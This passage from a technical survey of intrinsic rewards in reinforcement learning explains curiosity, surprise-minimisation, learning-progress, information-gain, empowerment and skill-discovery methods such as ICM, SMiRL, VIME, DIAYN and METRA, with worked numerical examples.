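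Mavor-Parker and colleagues first checked this with pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by an identical image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary error reward stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the corrected reward became equal for both kinds of pair. They also tested agents in grid worlds with four or six rooms. The two rewards led to similar exploration when there was no television, but when there was one that the agent could switch, only agents with the corrected reward explored much of the environment.

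The subtraction depends on a good estimate of the variance. If the network classifies a difficult but learnable event as noise, the agent loses the reward for learning it, and early in training the network has little data to distinguish the two. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* argues that most fixes have a similar weakness, because they need either strong assumptions about the states or a lot of data, so noise dominates exploration at the start. The paper still described the problem as open in 2025.

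Other repairs change what the agent has to predict or remember. RND does this, but it handles coin tosses better than a stream of new pictures. Another approach trains several forward models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. All of them eventually predict 0.5 for the coin, so the reward disappears, but the agent has to train several networks. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) calls the failure the "couch-potato" problem. Its agent stores observations in memory and is rewarded for observations that are hard to reach from the stored ones. A new channel is one button press away from the last, so it earns little. The method outperformed ICM in 3D environments. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bases its reward on images that a network reconstructs from compressed features and the agent's action. It reports that its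 agent also outperformed ICM and RND and didn't get trapped. Rewarding improvement in prediction, as Schmidhuber did in 1991, addresses the cause directly, since a model never gets better at predicting a fair coin.

### Curiosity about distant futures

ICM predicts only one step ahead. C-TeC, the method that Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) present in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, rewards the agent for actions whose longer-term consequences are hard to tell. A network receives a state and action together with several candidate future states, and it learns to pick the one that really followed in the same run. It does this by giving the state and action features φ(s, a) that lie close to the features ψ(s_f) of the true future state s_f. The reward is the distance that remains:

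r_int = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖

The program picks s_f at random from later in the run, with near futures more likely than distant ones. With a perfect network, the average reward would be highest when the futures that follow an action are as varied as everything the agent has seen so far. Suppose the stored experience covers eight rooms equally. An action that always leads to the same room would then earn −ln 8, or about −2.08, and an action that leads to all eight equally often would earn 0, the maximum. The reward therefore favours places from which the agent can reach many known places. It doesn't fade to zero as ICM's does, and Mohamed and colleagues suggest this may explain why it leads to better coverage.

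Random pictures that come from the same distribution at every step don't help the network match a state to its future, so its features can leave them out. In a grid, C-TeC explored equally well with and without a noisy television. In simulated tasks with an ant-like robot, a humanoid and an arm, it covered more positions than ICM, RND and APT, the entropy method from the previous section. With C-TeC, the humanoid learned to escape a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which it didn't learn with any of the other methods. In *Craftax-Classic*, a survival game, C-TeC agents made more tools and reached more of the game's other achievements than agents with ICM or RND.

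The results were less clear against ETD, a recent method that rewards states far in time from those in its memory. C-TeC did better with the humanoid and in a version of the survival game, ETD did better with the arm, and the two were about equal in an ant maze. Mohamed and colleagues leave learning from images to future work, so C-TeC has not yet been tested in the conditions that ICM was built for.

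### Behaviours that come and go

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) recorded what agents did throughout training instead of only at the end. They simulated a robot arm with two cubes and a small humanoid, and trained each robot for 100,000 episodes with no task reward. The reward was tanh(10 × squared prediction error), which keeps it below 1. A squared error of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.76, and a squared error of 0.01 gives 0.10. The table shows one run for each robot, with approximate times.

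| Episodes | Robot arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 | Starts pushing both cubes around | Learns to stay upright |
| 15,000 | Prefers the red cube and starts lifting it | Stumbles forwards and backwards |
| 25,000–30,000 | Lifts a cube without using the sloping walls | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| 40,000 | Carries cubes over long distances and out of the workspace | Balances on one foot, catches itself when falling, sits down |
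| 55,000 | | Walks again, with quick turns and safe backward leaps |
| 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Returns to balancing, with bent knees |
| 80,000 | Tries to move both cubes at once | |

These behaviours did not last. As the arm kept lifting the red cube, its world model got better at predicting the result and the reward fell. The policy then shifted towards behaviour with a higher reward, such as moving the cube elsewhere, which overwrote the old behaviour in the same network. Groth and colleagues call this a crucial drawback. Some behaviours, such as the humanoid's balancing, did return, but the reward does not guarantee this.

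Curiosity only partly explains the humanoid's balance. An episode ended as soon as the robot was about to fall, and the reward was never negative, so staying upright gave it more time to collect reward. Burda and colleagues had removed the end-of-episode signal to avoid this effect.

To keep the behaviours, Groth and colleagues saved a snapshot of the policy every 100 episodes. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it use five randomly chosen snapshots as fixed skills during exploration. Snapshots from episodes 10,000 to 30,000 sped up learning considerably, to about the speed of a system with hand-designed extra rewards for reaching and moving the cube. Snapshots from the first 10,000 episodes, before the arm could lift reliably, were less useful.

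This is good evidence that curiosity can produce reusable skills, but the test was favourable. The arm had already done the task with the same cube, and the comparison did not include an agent that learned with neither snapshots nor extra rewards. Groth and colleagues also knew when lifting had appeared. It remained an open question how a program could recognise which of its temporary behaviours are worth keeping.

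### Rewards for avoiding surprise

Berseth and colleagues reversed the reward. Their agent, SMiRL, earns more in states that resemble what it has already seen in the current episode:

r_int = log p(s)

Here p is a probability model that the program fits to the episode's earlier states. A state with probability 0.5 earns a reward of −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 earns −4.61. The policy also receives the model's parameters and the number of steps so far, much as Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave their policy the visit counts, so the reward no longer changes in ways the policy can't observe.

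An agent rewarded for minimising surprise could just stand still in an environment where nothing happens. Berseth and colleagues tested their surprise-minimising method, SMiRL, in environments that become disordered unless the agent acts. In *Tetris*, where blocks keep falling, the SMiRL agent learned to clear rows and stopped losing, matching an agent trained on the real task reward. In *Doom*, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, and one on a pedestal learned to stay up while objects hit it. Humanoids with novelty rewards jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal, since falling produces a greater variety of states.

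Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of an agent's states with that of random play to show where each reward is useful. In *Tetris*, RND's entropy was only 1.5 higher than random play's, while SMiRL's was 11.9 lower. Novel states arise in the game even without an agent seeking them, and keeping order takes skill. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, RND's entropy was 17.2 higher and SMiRL's only 2.9 lower, so finding varied states takes skill and avoiding them takes little. Most of the Atari games they examined were not clearly unstable in the way *Tetris* is, and they expected SMiRL to do poorly on them.

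An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise may still need to explore. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent had to go through doors that moved every episode to reach a safe room. The best policy accepted more surprise at first to get there, but SMiRL learned this policy only with an added count bonus, which rewards novelty. Novelty rewards also helped the humanoid stay on a treadmill longer. The two rewards can work together because the novelty reward compares a state with everything the agent has ever seen, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode.

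The behaviour a SMiRL agent learns also depends on what it treats as familiar. When Berseth and colleagues filled the *Tetris* model's memory with a checkerboard image before play began, the agent arranged its blocks in that pattern. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), an agent set energy prices in a simulation and received the SMiRL reward in addition to its task reward. A weight of about 0.12 on the SMiRL reward worked best, and energy use was steadier than with the task reward alone.

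## Rewards for learning progress and information gain

Learning progress is the amount by which an agent's prediction error falls as it gains experience. To turn it into a reward, a program compares the average error over two periods:

r_int = (average error in the earlier window) − (average error in the later window)

For the lamp switch in the previous section, the first press lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.0625, for a reward of 0.1875, and the second lowers it to 0.0156, for a reward of 0.0469. The error for a fair coin stays at 0.25, so tossing it gives no reward. The agent gets no reward where it has nothing left to learn or where it cannot learn.

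Information gain is based on the agent's beliefs instead of its errors. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might work, and the entropy H of these probabilities measures its uncertainty in bits. The information gain from an observation is the expected fall in that uncertainty:

IG = H(beliefs before) − average of H(beliefs after)

An agent that knows a coin is fair gains no information about the coin by tossing it. If the agent knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, each equally likely, the first toss gives one bit and later tosses give none. If the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, a head raises the probability that it is two-headed from 1/2 to 2/3, and a tail rules that out, so the first toss gives 0.31 bits on average. A reward for surprise would average 0.81 bits for the same toss, because it also includes the 0.50 bits of randomness that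 the agent can never learn to predict.

An agent can calculate learning progress from a record of its past errors alone, but the reward is based on the assumption that an activity that recently brought progress will continue to do so. The agent can calculate information gain before it acts, but it needs a list of possible worlds and a probability for each.

### A robot on a play mat

In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested a learning-progress reward on a Sony AIBO robot dog. They put it on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite, hit or look at. The robot chose how to move its head and whether to bite or hit, and it tried to predict what its sensors would register.

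The program divided the robot's possible situations and actions into regions, with a separate predictor and error record for each. The robot usually chose an action from the region where error had recently fallen fastest, and sometimes acted at random. The regions are essential because, if the program compared errors across all activities, the robot could lower its error just by switching from a hard activity to an easy one, without learning anything.

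The robot started with disorganised movements, then concentrated on one type of action at a time without a particular target, and later directed its bites and blows at toys that responded. Nobody had programmed this order. Easy activities stopped earning a reward once the robot could predict them, and harder ones then offered more progress. The method suited a robot with a few hand-chosen sensor readings and actions, but dividing up the space of all possible camera images in this way would be impractical.

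### Approximations for neural networks

VIME, a method that Houthooft, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates information gain for a neural network that predicts what an action will do. The network stores a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set of weights. The reward measures how far an observation shifts this distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the updated distribution from the previous one. If these distributions were exact, the average of this reward over the possible observations would equal the information gain. VIME uses approximate distributions because exact ones would take too much computation for a large network.

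Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, work out the simplest case, a single weight w with a normal distribution whose standard deviation σ stays fixed:

KL = (w_new − w_old)² / 2σ²

Moving the weight by 0.1 gives a reward of 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) if σ is 0.1, but only 0.005 nats if σ is 1. The agent therefore gets a larger reward when an observation changes a belief it was confident about.

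Ensemble disagreement, which Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed in 2019, uses several ordinary networks instead of one network with uncertain weights. The networks start from different random weights and learn to predict the results of actions. The reward is the variance of their predictions. If five networks give an event probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the reward is 0.08. An agent with a world model can also calculate the disagreement for imagined actions, so it can plan a route to something it has never seen. However, similar networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, and the agent then gets no reward for checking it.

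γ-Progress, from work by Kim, Sano and colleagues in 2020, measures learning progress without storing a long history of errors. The program keeps a second copy of the model that changes more slowly:

θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new

The reward is the error of an old copy of the model minus the error of the new copy on the same observation. The old copy is updated by mixing in the new one, and γ is the mixing weight, not the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the old copy reflects roughly the last 100 updates, and with γ = 0.999, roughly the last 1,000. A short lag between the copies makes real improvement hard to detect, while a long lag keeps rewarding the agent for things it learned some time ago.

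### Fourteen rewards and two kinds of learner

Linke and colleagues tested 14 intrinsic rewards in a problem with no places to explore. At each step, the agent chooses one of several changing numbers to observe. Each number c has its own predictor, which moves its estimate w towards the observed value:

w ← w + α(c − w)

The learning rate α controls how far each update moves the estimate. In the simplest problem, one number is constant, one drifts, and two are random noise around zero. A good agent learns the constant and the averages of the two noisy numbers, then spends most of its time on the drifting number, because only that estimate keeps going out of date. Linke and colleagues tried about 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings, ran each 200 times, and reported the best settings for each reward.

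Learning progress requires the error to fall, whereas amount of learning requires only that the predictor changes. The simplest measure of amount is weight change, α|c − w|, where α is the learning rate, c is the observed value and w is the current estimate. With a fixed learning rate, this reward draws the agent to the noisy numbers. If α is 0.1 and the agent observes only one of the numbers throughout, it receives about 0.082 per step from any noisy number and about 0.058 from the drifting one. The estimates for the noisy numbers are already as good as they can get, but they still move towards each new value, and the agent is rewarded for that movement.

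The result changes when each predictor adjusts its own learning rate. Linke and colleagues used an algorithm called Autostep, which keeps α high while successive errors have the same sign and lowers it when the signs alternate. If α falls to 0.01 for the noisy numbers and rises to 0.5 for the drifting one, the rewards become about 0.008 for the noisy numbers and 0.146 for the drifting one. The KL reward above, an approximate form of Bayesian surprise, followed the same pattern: it drew the agent to noise when the learning rate was fixed, but to the drifting number when the predictors adjusted their own rates.

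Self-adjusting learners did not improve results with Oudeyer and colleagues' measure of learning progress. The table shows which numbers the agent mostly observed in the four-number problem, and the average error with self-adjusting learners.

| Reward | Fixed learning rate | Self-adjusting learning rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | Noisy numbers | Drifting number | 0.108 |
| Average error, scaled by its usual spread | Drifting number | Drifting number | 0.109 |
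| Change in the variance of the estimate | Drifting number | Drifting number | 0.110 |
| Learning progress | Drifting number, with one of 12 window settings | All about equally | 0.124 |

A predictor that tracks a drifting number learns at every step, but its error stays roughly constant, so a reward for falling error is close to zero. With a fixed learning rate, rewarding learning progress favoured the drifting number only when the predictors learned slowly, and slow learning made their predictions worse.

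Noisy observations also make progress hard to measure. Suppose an agent compares two separate averages of ten squared errors on noise with variance 1. The averages typically differ by about 0.5 even though the agent has learned nothing, and the version that Linke and colleagues tested counts every such difference as progress because it takes the absolute value. With windows of 1,000 errors, the typical difference falls to about 0.05, but the agent waits much longer for a signal. The one setting that worked used windows of about 1,000 steps, and it stopped working when Linke and colleagues chose actions with a different algorithm.

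A harder problem had eight numbers, one of which sometimes made a large jump. Weight change again gave the lowest error. Bayesian surprise led the agent to watch the jumping number almost all the time, and its error was higher than if it had chosen at random. Linke and colleagues conclude that researchers should improve the learners and keep the reward simple. Their evidence comes from separate predictors with one weight each. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the approach works in large systems, where many predictions share the same experience.

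### Choosing goals to practise

Learning progress can also determine which goal an agent practises next. The agent is still rewarded for success at the chosen goal, but it spends its time on goals where its success rate is changing. In CURIOUS (Colas et al., 2019), a simulated robot arm practised several types of goal, such as reaching a position or moving a cube. It more often chose the types where its absolute learning progress was largest.

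Using the absolute value of learning progress makes the agent return to skills it is losing. If its success rate rises from 20% to 50% on one goal and falls from 90% to 60% on another, both goals score 0.3. A goal it has mastered and a goal it always fails both score close to zero.

An agent with thousands of goals can't keep testing itself on each of them. If it updates a goal's success rate only when it practises that goal, it also misses improvements that carry over from similar goals. CURIOUS and other earlier methods relied on experts to put related goals into groups. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, replace the groups with a language model that reads a goal and predicts the agent's chance of success. It learns from recent successes and failures, and because it represents similar goals in similar ways, practice on one goal also updates its predictions for related ones.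 The program keeps older versions of the predictor and calculates

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_past(g)|

where C is the predicted chance of success at goal g. The agent usually picks goals in proportion to this score. It picks all its goals at random at first, and the random share falls to 20% over training.

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text environment in which a language-model agent follows written instructions. With MAGELLAN, the agent mastered every goal, while earlier progress methods failed unless experts grouped the goals. MAGELLAN also predicted progress on goals it had not seen before, which helped the agent adapt when the set of goals changed. Keeping the language model's weights fixed gave poor results, so its existing knowledge of language was not enough.

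Little-Zoo suited the method because Gaven and colleagues built it around hidden families of goals that a language model can recognise from common sense. When goals have similar descriptions but require very different skills, the predictor could wrongly treat progress on one as progress on another.

### When the best policy avoids information

An agent with one of these rewards may explore badly because the reward is flawed or because the agent hasn't learned the optimal policy for it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026) isolates the effect of the reward by studying exact optimal policies. Its main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings.

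At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the first output shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In play mode, the first output is random and the display stays on. The agent's buttons set the digit on the display, and a fair coin sets its colour. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. It knows from the start how the display works, so it learns nothing by playing with it.

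The paper compares policies by asking whether the record from one could be used to simulate the record from another, whichever possible world is real. An agent that inspected can copy its alarm observations and generate the display's output from the known rule. An agent that played cannot generate the inspection answer. A silent alarm may still ring later, so in at least one possible world the agent does no better than guessing. If an agent inspects with probability s, its error in simulating the inspection is (1 − s)/2, however long it waits. Always inspecting is therefore strictly more informative than any other policy.

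Three common types of reward nevertheless have best policies that never inspect:

- **Counts.** The bonus for an output is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has seen it. An agent that inspects sees the same blank output at almost every step, and over 64 steps it earns at most about 16.6. An agent that plays and always presses the button for the second digit earns at least 19.5.
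- **Surprise.** Both modes earn 2 bits at startup. After that, every look at the active display earns one bit for the random colour, while the blank display earns nothing. Playing is best for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- **Empowerment.** This reward measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes. The agent controls the digit in play mode, which is worth one bit each time the display updates. When the display is off, it controls nothing.

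An agent rewarded for information gain chooses to inspect for every discount factor below 1 and every finite number of steps. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, and each further delay is half as likely as the one before, so its total uncertainty is 2 bits. Inspection resolves one bit immediately, while an agent that plays gathers information more slowly as it waits for the alarm.

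The preference disappears if the agent adds up its information gain over an endless run without discounting, because every policy then earns exactly 2 bits. An agent that plays will eventually hear any alarm that rings, and after ten silent checks it is 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring. On average, its remaining uncertainty shrinks to zero. But if the alarm is set to ring at the millionth check, the agent spends a very long time wrongly confident that it will never ring. This barely affects the average because such a long delay is so unlikely.

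When there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, the paper proves that a strictly more informative policy always earns more total information gain, even without a discount. If any policy can simulate all the others, only policies that can do so earn the maximum. The proof uses the probability of the least likely world to limit the error in any one world. If that probability is 1%, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.01 in any one world. With infinitely many worlds, there is no smallest probability to provide such a limit.

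The paper also proves a similar result for infinite sets of worlds that are compact, which means roughly that any sequence of worlds in the set has a subsequence that approaches a world in the set. The result requires that the agent give every world some probability and that its initial uncertainty be finite. The set of alarm worlds is not compact. As the delay grows, these worlds approach one that is not in the set, where inspecting the machine indicates that an alarm will sound but it never does.

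How a program measures the change in beliefs also affects which choice earns the agent more reward. In a second example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never find out the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first choice and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the first choice earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, so the agent earns more by learning fewer bits in more steps.

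A reward for learning progress can also fail when it measures improvement in how compactly a program can describe what the agent has seen. In a third example, one button reveals an unknown fact about the world and the other gives the result of a coin toss. The machine then repeats its first answer forever. If the program doesn't include which button is informative, the records from the two buttons look alike. An optimal policy presses the uninformative button under at least one of the two possible wirings. Information gain avoids this mistake because its calculation includes which button reveals the fact.

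These results assume exact beliefs and perfect optimisation, which VIME and similar methods lack, so they do not predict what a trained network will do. An agent may also collect useful information during training that its final policy would not collect. The paper constructs a score that always favours the more informative policy, but proves that no general algorithm can calculate it. Simplified versions had mixed results. One beat a reward based on squared changes in belief in 18 of 22 small sets of worlds, tied in two and lost in two, but an earlier test had produced no wins.

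### Curiosity rewards from in-context learners

Measuring learning progress usually means retraining a world model after each observation, and computing information gain exactly requires probabilities for every possible world. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, asked whether a pretrained sequence model could avoid both requirements. Such a model is capable of in-context learning, which means it can improve its predictions by using earlier observations in its input, without changing its weights.

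Their proposed reward measures how much one observation helps the model predict all later observations. The model predicts each later observation twice, once with the earlier one in its input and once with it masked. The reward is the total improvement in log probability. For the coin with either two heads or two tails, seeing the first toss raises the probability of the second result from 1/2 to 1, a gain of one bit. From the third toss on, the model can already tell which coin it is from the second toss, so masking the first makes no difference. The total reward is therefore one bit, the same as the information gain.

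The reward can be too high or too low. An agent that already knows all the physics can still predict a ball's next position better after seeing where the ball is, and the reward wrongly counts this as learning. The reward also leaves out knowledge that doesn't help with later predictions in the same episode, so the last coin toss in an episode earns nothing. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions can equal information gain in every environment. Schmidhuber's learning progress requires the model to predict an observation again from the same situation after learning from it, and an in-context learner has no general way to do this.

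Both rewards work better when each result depends only on the current action and the unknown facts, as in a series of separate experiments. The program can then calculate Schmidhuber's reward using the model's probability of the same result if the agent repeated the action. For the coin that is either fair or two-headed, this reward averages 0.36 bits for the first toss, compared with a true information gain of 0.31. The new reward is 0.07 bits if one more toss follows, and approaches 0.31 as the number of later tosses grows. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the true information gain always lies between the two rewards.

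They tested the rewards in three environments of this kind: estimating an unknown function from noisy measurements, breaking codes in the game *Mastermind*, and discovering how potions transform stones in *Alchemy*. A reward for surprise worked well in *Mastermind* and *Alchemy* when there was no noise. With noise, it did worse than random choices in all three environments, while the new reward and Schmidhuber's still worked well. In the function estimation task, agents trained with either of these two rewards matched an agent trained directly on the accuracy of the final estimate.

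The proofs assume that the sequence model makes ideal predictions. Elmoznino and colleagues trained their model on data from random actions in the same kinds of environment, and they warn that its predictions can get worse once a curiosity-driven policy collects different data. Large models trained on broad data are often poorly calibrated, which would also distort the reward. Elmoznino and colleagues did not test environments where one observation affects the next, which include most games and robot tasks.

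## Rewards for control and for diverse skills

A reward for information gain runs out once the agent knows how its environment works. A reward for control can continue, because it depends on what the agent is able to do. The standard measure of control is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest mutual information the agent can create between its action A and the next state S′ when it starts from state s:

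ℰ(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions available in s. Communications engineers call this quantity channel capacity, the most information a channel can carry per use. Here the agent sends information by choosing an action and receives it afterwards through its sensors.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, splits the mutual information into two parts:

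I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first part is the variety of next states, and the second is the uncertainty about the next state once the action is known. In the middle of an open grid, an agent that can go up, down, left or right has four distinct outcomes and an empowerment of 2 bits. In a dead end, three of the moves leave it where it is, so it has two outcomes and an empowerment of 1 bit. If it is stuck, every action has the same outcome and its empowerment is 0. The dead end also shows why the definition includes a maximum. If the agent chose all four moves equally often, it would leave only a quarter of the time and the mutual information would be 0.81 bits. Choosing the open direction half the time raises this to 1 bit.

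Random events don't add to empowerment. On an icy floor where every move sends the agent to a random neighbouring square, both terms in the formula equal 2 bits, so empowerment is 0. If each move works half the time and otherwise has a random result, empowerment is about 0.45 bits.

An agent rewarded for empowerment learns to go where it can reliably reach many different states, and to stay out of corners and traps. An early demonstration used empowerment to balance a pole on a cart with no reward for balancing. The agent has more options when the pole is upright than when it has fallen, because an upright pole can go either way.

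### Estimating empowerment

Belikov derives a practical reward from an inverse model like the one in ICM, which guesses the agent's action:

r_int = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

Here q is the probability that the inverse model gives to the action the agent took, and π is the probability that the policy gave it. In the open square, with all four moves equally likely, a perfect inverse model always gives q = 1, so the reward is 2 bits. If the agent is stuck, the best the model can do is give each move equal probability, so q is 1/4 and the reward is 0. On average the reward never exceeds the true mutual information, so it never exceeds empowerment either. A model that predicts the next state would also work, but it is usually harder to train because a state has many possible successors, while few actions could have produced a given transition.

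One step is often too short to show what an agent can control. Suppose a machine has two buttons and a display that stays at 0 after the first press. After the second, it shows 1 if the agent pressed different buttons and 0 if it pressed the same one twice. If the agent chooses at random and forgets its first press, neither press alone gives it any information about the display, although the two together determine what it shows. The agent's one-step reward is therefore always 0, but its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

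The amount of computation grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With four actions and ten steps, there are 1,048,576 action sequences to consider. If the agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, the probability of a sequence also depends on all the paths the agent might have taken. Belikov calls this calculation intractable except in the simplest cases.

With continuous actions, such as motor forces, empowerment can be infinite. In a simulation without noise, the next state can reveal the exact force, so a single action can carry unlimited information. An agent can also raise its reward by using larger forces. Designers therefore have to limit the range of actions and add some noise.

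### Getting stuck on a toy

A very controllable object can give an agent more reward than the rest of the environment. An agent that can set a switch to any of 1,024 positions gets 10 bits of reward per step from it, five times as much as from an open square in the grid. Belikov calls staying with such an object "camping on a toy". The best policy in the previous section's alarm example favoured the controllable display for the same reason. Communication can have the same effect. If one agent sends random messages and a second agent has a fixed, distinct reply to each, the first earns the highest possible reward even though the messages mean nothing.

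Belikov doubts that changes to the agent alone can solve this and proposes changing the environment. Each action would use energy, and an agent with little energy would move less precisely. This would lower its empowerment, so the agent would have to leave its toy to find food. He outlines a predator–prey simulation to test the idea but gives no results.

### From actions to skills

Another way to extend control over longer periods is to treat a whole pattern of behaviour as one action. At the start of each episode, the program picks a code z, which the policy keeps until the episode ends. The policy with a particular z is a skill. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of skill discovery as a use of empowerment, in which the agent is rewarded for behaviour from which z can be recovered.

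Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, presented the best-known method of this kind, DIAYN. Its objective has three terms:

F = I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

The first term is large when the skill an agent is using can be identified from the states it visits. The second favours varied actions. The third subtracts any information about the skill that the actions provide and the state does not. Without this third term, a robot could create a new skill by gripping a cup slightly harder without moving it, even though an observer couldn't see the difference.

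The reward follows from this objective in five steps:

1. By definition, I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) and I(A; Z | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z).
2. Substituting these into F cancels H(A | S) and leaves F = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z).
3. The first two entropies are averages of log probabilities, so H(Z) − H(Z | S) is the average of log p(z | s) − log p(z).
4. The agent doesn't know p(z | s), the true probability of a skill given a state. A second network, the discriminator, learns to estimate it as q(z | s). Using q in place of p can only lower the average, because the difference is a KL divergence, which is never negative.
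5. The expression inside the average becomes the reward for each step:

r_int = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

The remaining term, H(A | S, Z), rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can. Eysenbach and colleagues maximised this term by using soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that already includes a bonus for random actions, and gave that bonus a weight of 0.1.

With eight equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/8. If the discriminator gives the right skill a probability q of 1, the reward is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. If q is 0.5, the reward is 1.39. A state that carries no information about the skill leaves q at 1/8, so the reward is 0. A misleading state pushes q below 1/8 and makes the reward negative. At q = 0.01, for example, it is −2.53. Improvements in the policy and the discriminator reinforce each other, since more distinct skills are easier to identify.

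The constant term log p(z) makes the reward positive most of the time, so the agent has a reason to stay alive, like Groth and colleagues' humanoid in the section on prediction error. Without this term, the reward would never be positive, and the best policy would end each episode as soon as possible. Some of DIAYN's balancing may therefore come from the constant and not from the search for diversity.

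DIAYN also chooses each skill with equal probability, so it keeps practising all of them. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned how often to use each skill. It chose the more distinct skills more often, so only those got enough practice to improve, and on a simulated two-legged runner it soon used only a handful.

### What DIAYN agents learned

When DIAYN learns two skills in a small grid, the best solution is to divide the squares in half, with each skill visiting the squares in its own half equally often. DIAYN also gives a bonus for random actions, but a skill has to act less randomly along the border to avoid crossing it. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the objective therefore favours divisions with short borders. In a building with two rooms, the border would tend to fall at the doorway.

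On simulated robots, the skills were more varied. The half cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at different speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. An ant-like robot learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though none of its skills took it in a straight line. In two classic control problems, balancing a pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill, the agent learned several different ways to solve each task without any task reward.

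Eysenbach and colleagues then tested whether the skills helped with tasks by taking the best skill for each robot's standard task and training it further with the task reward. The pretrained network learned faster than a new one on the half cheetah, the hopper and the ant, averaged over five runs. The comparison doesn't count the steps spent learning the skills, so it shows a saving only when that practice takes few resources or is shared across many tasks.

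In a second test, a higher-level policy chose which fixed skill to use for the next 10 steps for the cheetah, or the next 100 for the ant. The cheetah had to jump hurdles, and the ant had to reach five points in the right order, with a reward only on reaching each one. This approach did better than two standard learning algorithms and VIME, the information-gain method. The ant improved further when the discriminator received only the robot's centre of mass, because the skills then had to differ in where the robot went. But limiting the input this way uses knowledge of the task, which a method without task rewards is not supposed to need.

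### Skills that barely differ

DIAYN's reward has a maximum, and an agent can nearly reach it with very small movements. Suppose one skill keeps a robot to the left of its starting point and another keeps it to the right, and under each skill the robot's position varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the averages are each 1 cm from the start, the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.88 at that skill's average position, and the reward there is 0.57. If the averages are each 2 cm from the start, the reward is 0.6928. The maximum for two skills is ln 2, or 0.6931, so walking another ten metres would add only 0.0003.

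Discounting further favours the short movement. If reaching a distant place delayed the reward by ten steps, a discount factor of 0.9 would reduce the reward to 35% of its original value. An agent will sometimes accept such a delay when it has no alternative. When Eysenbach and colleagues put an agent in a narrow hallway leading to a large room, its skills shared the hallway before spreading out in the room. In an open space, the skills can separate immediately.

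Belikov gives the example of an agent that starts at the centre of a circle. Its skills can divide the circle into slices like a cake, and each skill only has to move the agent a short way into its own slice. Adding more skills makes the slices thinner but doesn't give the agent much reason to go further out.

A body with many joints makes the problem worse. Three joints that can each be bent or straight give eight poses, so an agent can make eight skills identifiable without taking a step. Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, warns that distinguishable regions become trivial to find as the number of observed features grows. He adds that early in training the discriminator can learn to recognise accidental quirks of random skills, and the agent then keeps those quirks instead of developing distinct behaviour. Limiting how sharply the discriminator's output can change between similar states reduces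 this effect.

Eysenbach and colleagues anticipated that a slight difference could be enough to tell skills apart, so they added the bonus for random actions. A skill that acts randomly must stay some distance from other skills, or it will stray into their states. The distance it needs depends on how random its actions are, so the bonus pushes skills apart only up to a point.

DIAYN has a related limitation when two skills should end in the same state. A robot might put a spoon in a mug by placing it or by scooping it up, but the discriminator can't identify the method from the final state, so the reward favours different endings. Belikov suggests splitting the code into two parts and having the discriminator identify one from the path and the other from the final state.

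### Rewarding distance travelled

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace the small movements to mutual information itself, which has no notion of distance. Doubling the size of every position leaves it unchanged. They replaced it with the Wasserstein dependency measure, which compares the same two probability distributions but also takes account of how far apart their states are. After some simplification, the reward is

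r_int = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The network φ maps each state to a point in a small learned space, and z is now a direction in that space. The reward is how far the agent moves along z in this space. If z points along the first axis and a step changes φ by (0.8, 0.6), the reward is 0.8. The reverse step gives a reward of −0.8, and standing still gives 0.

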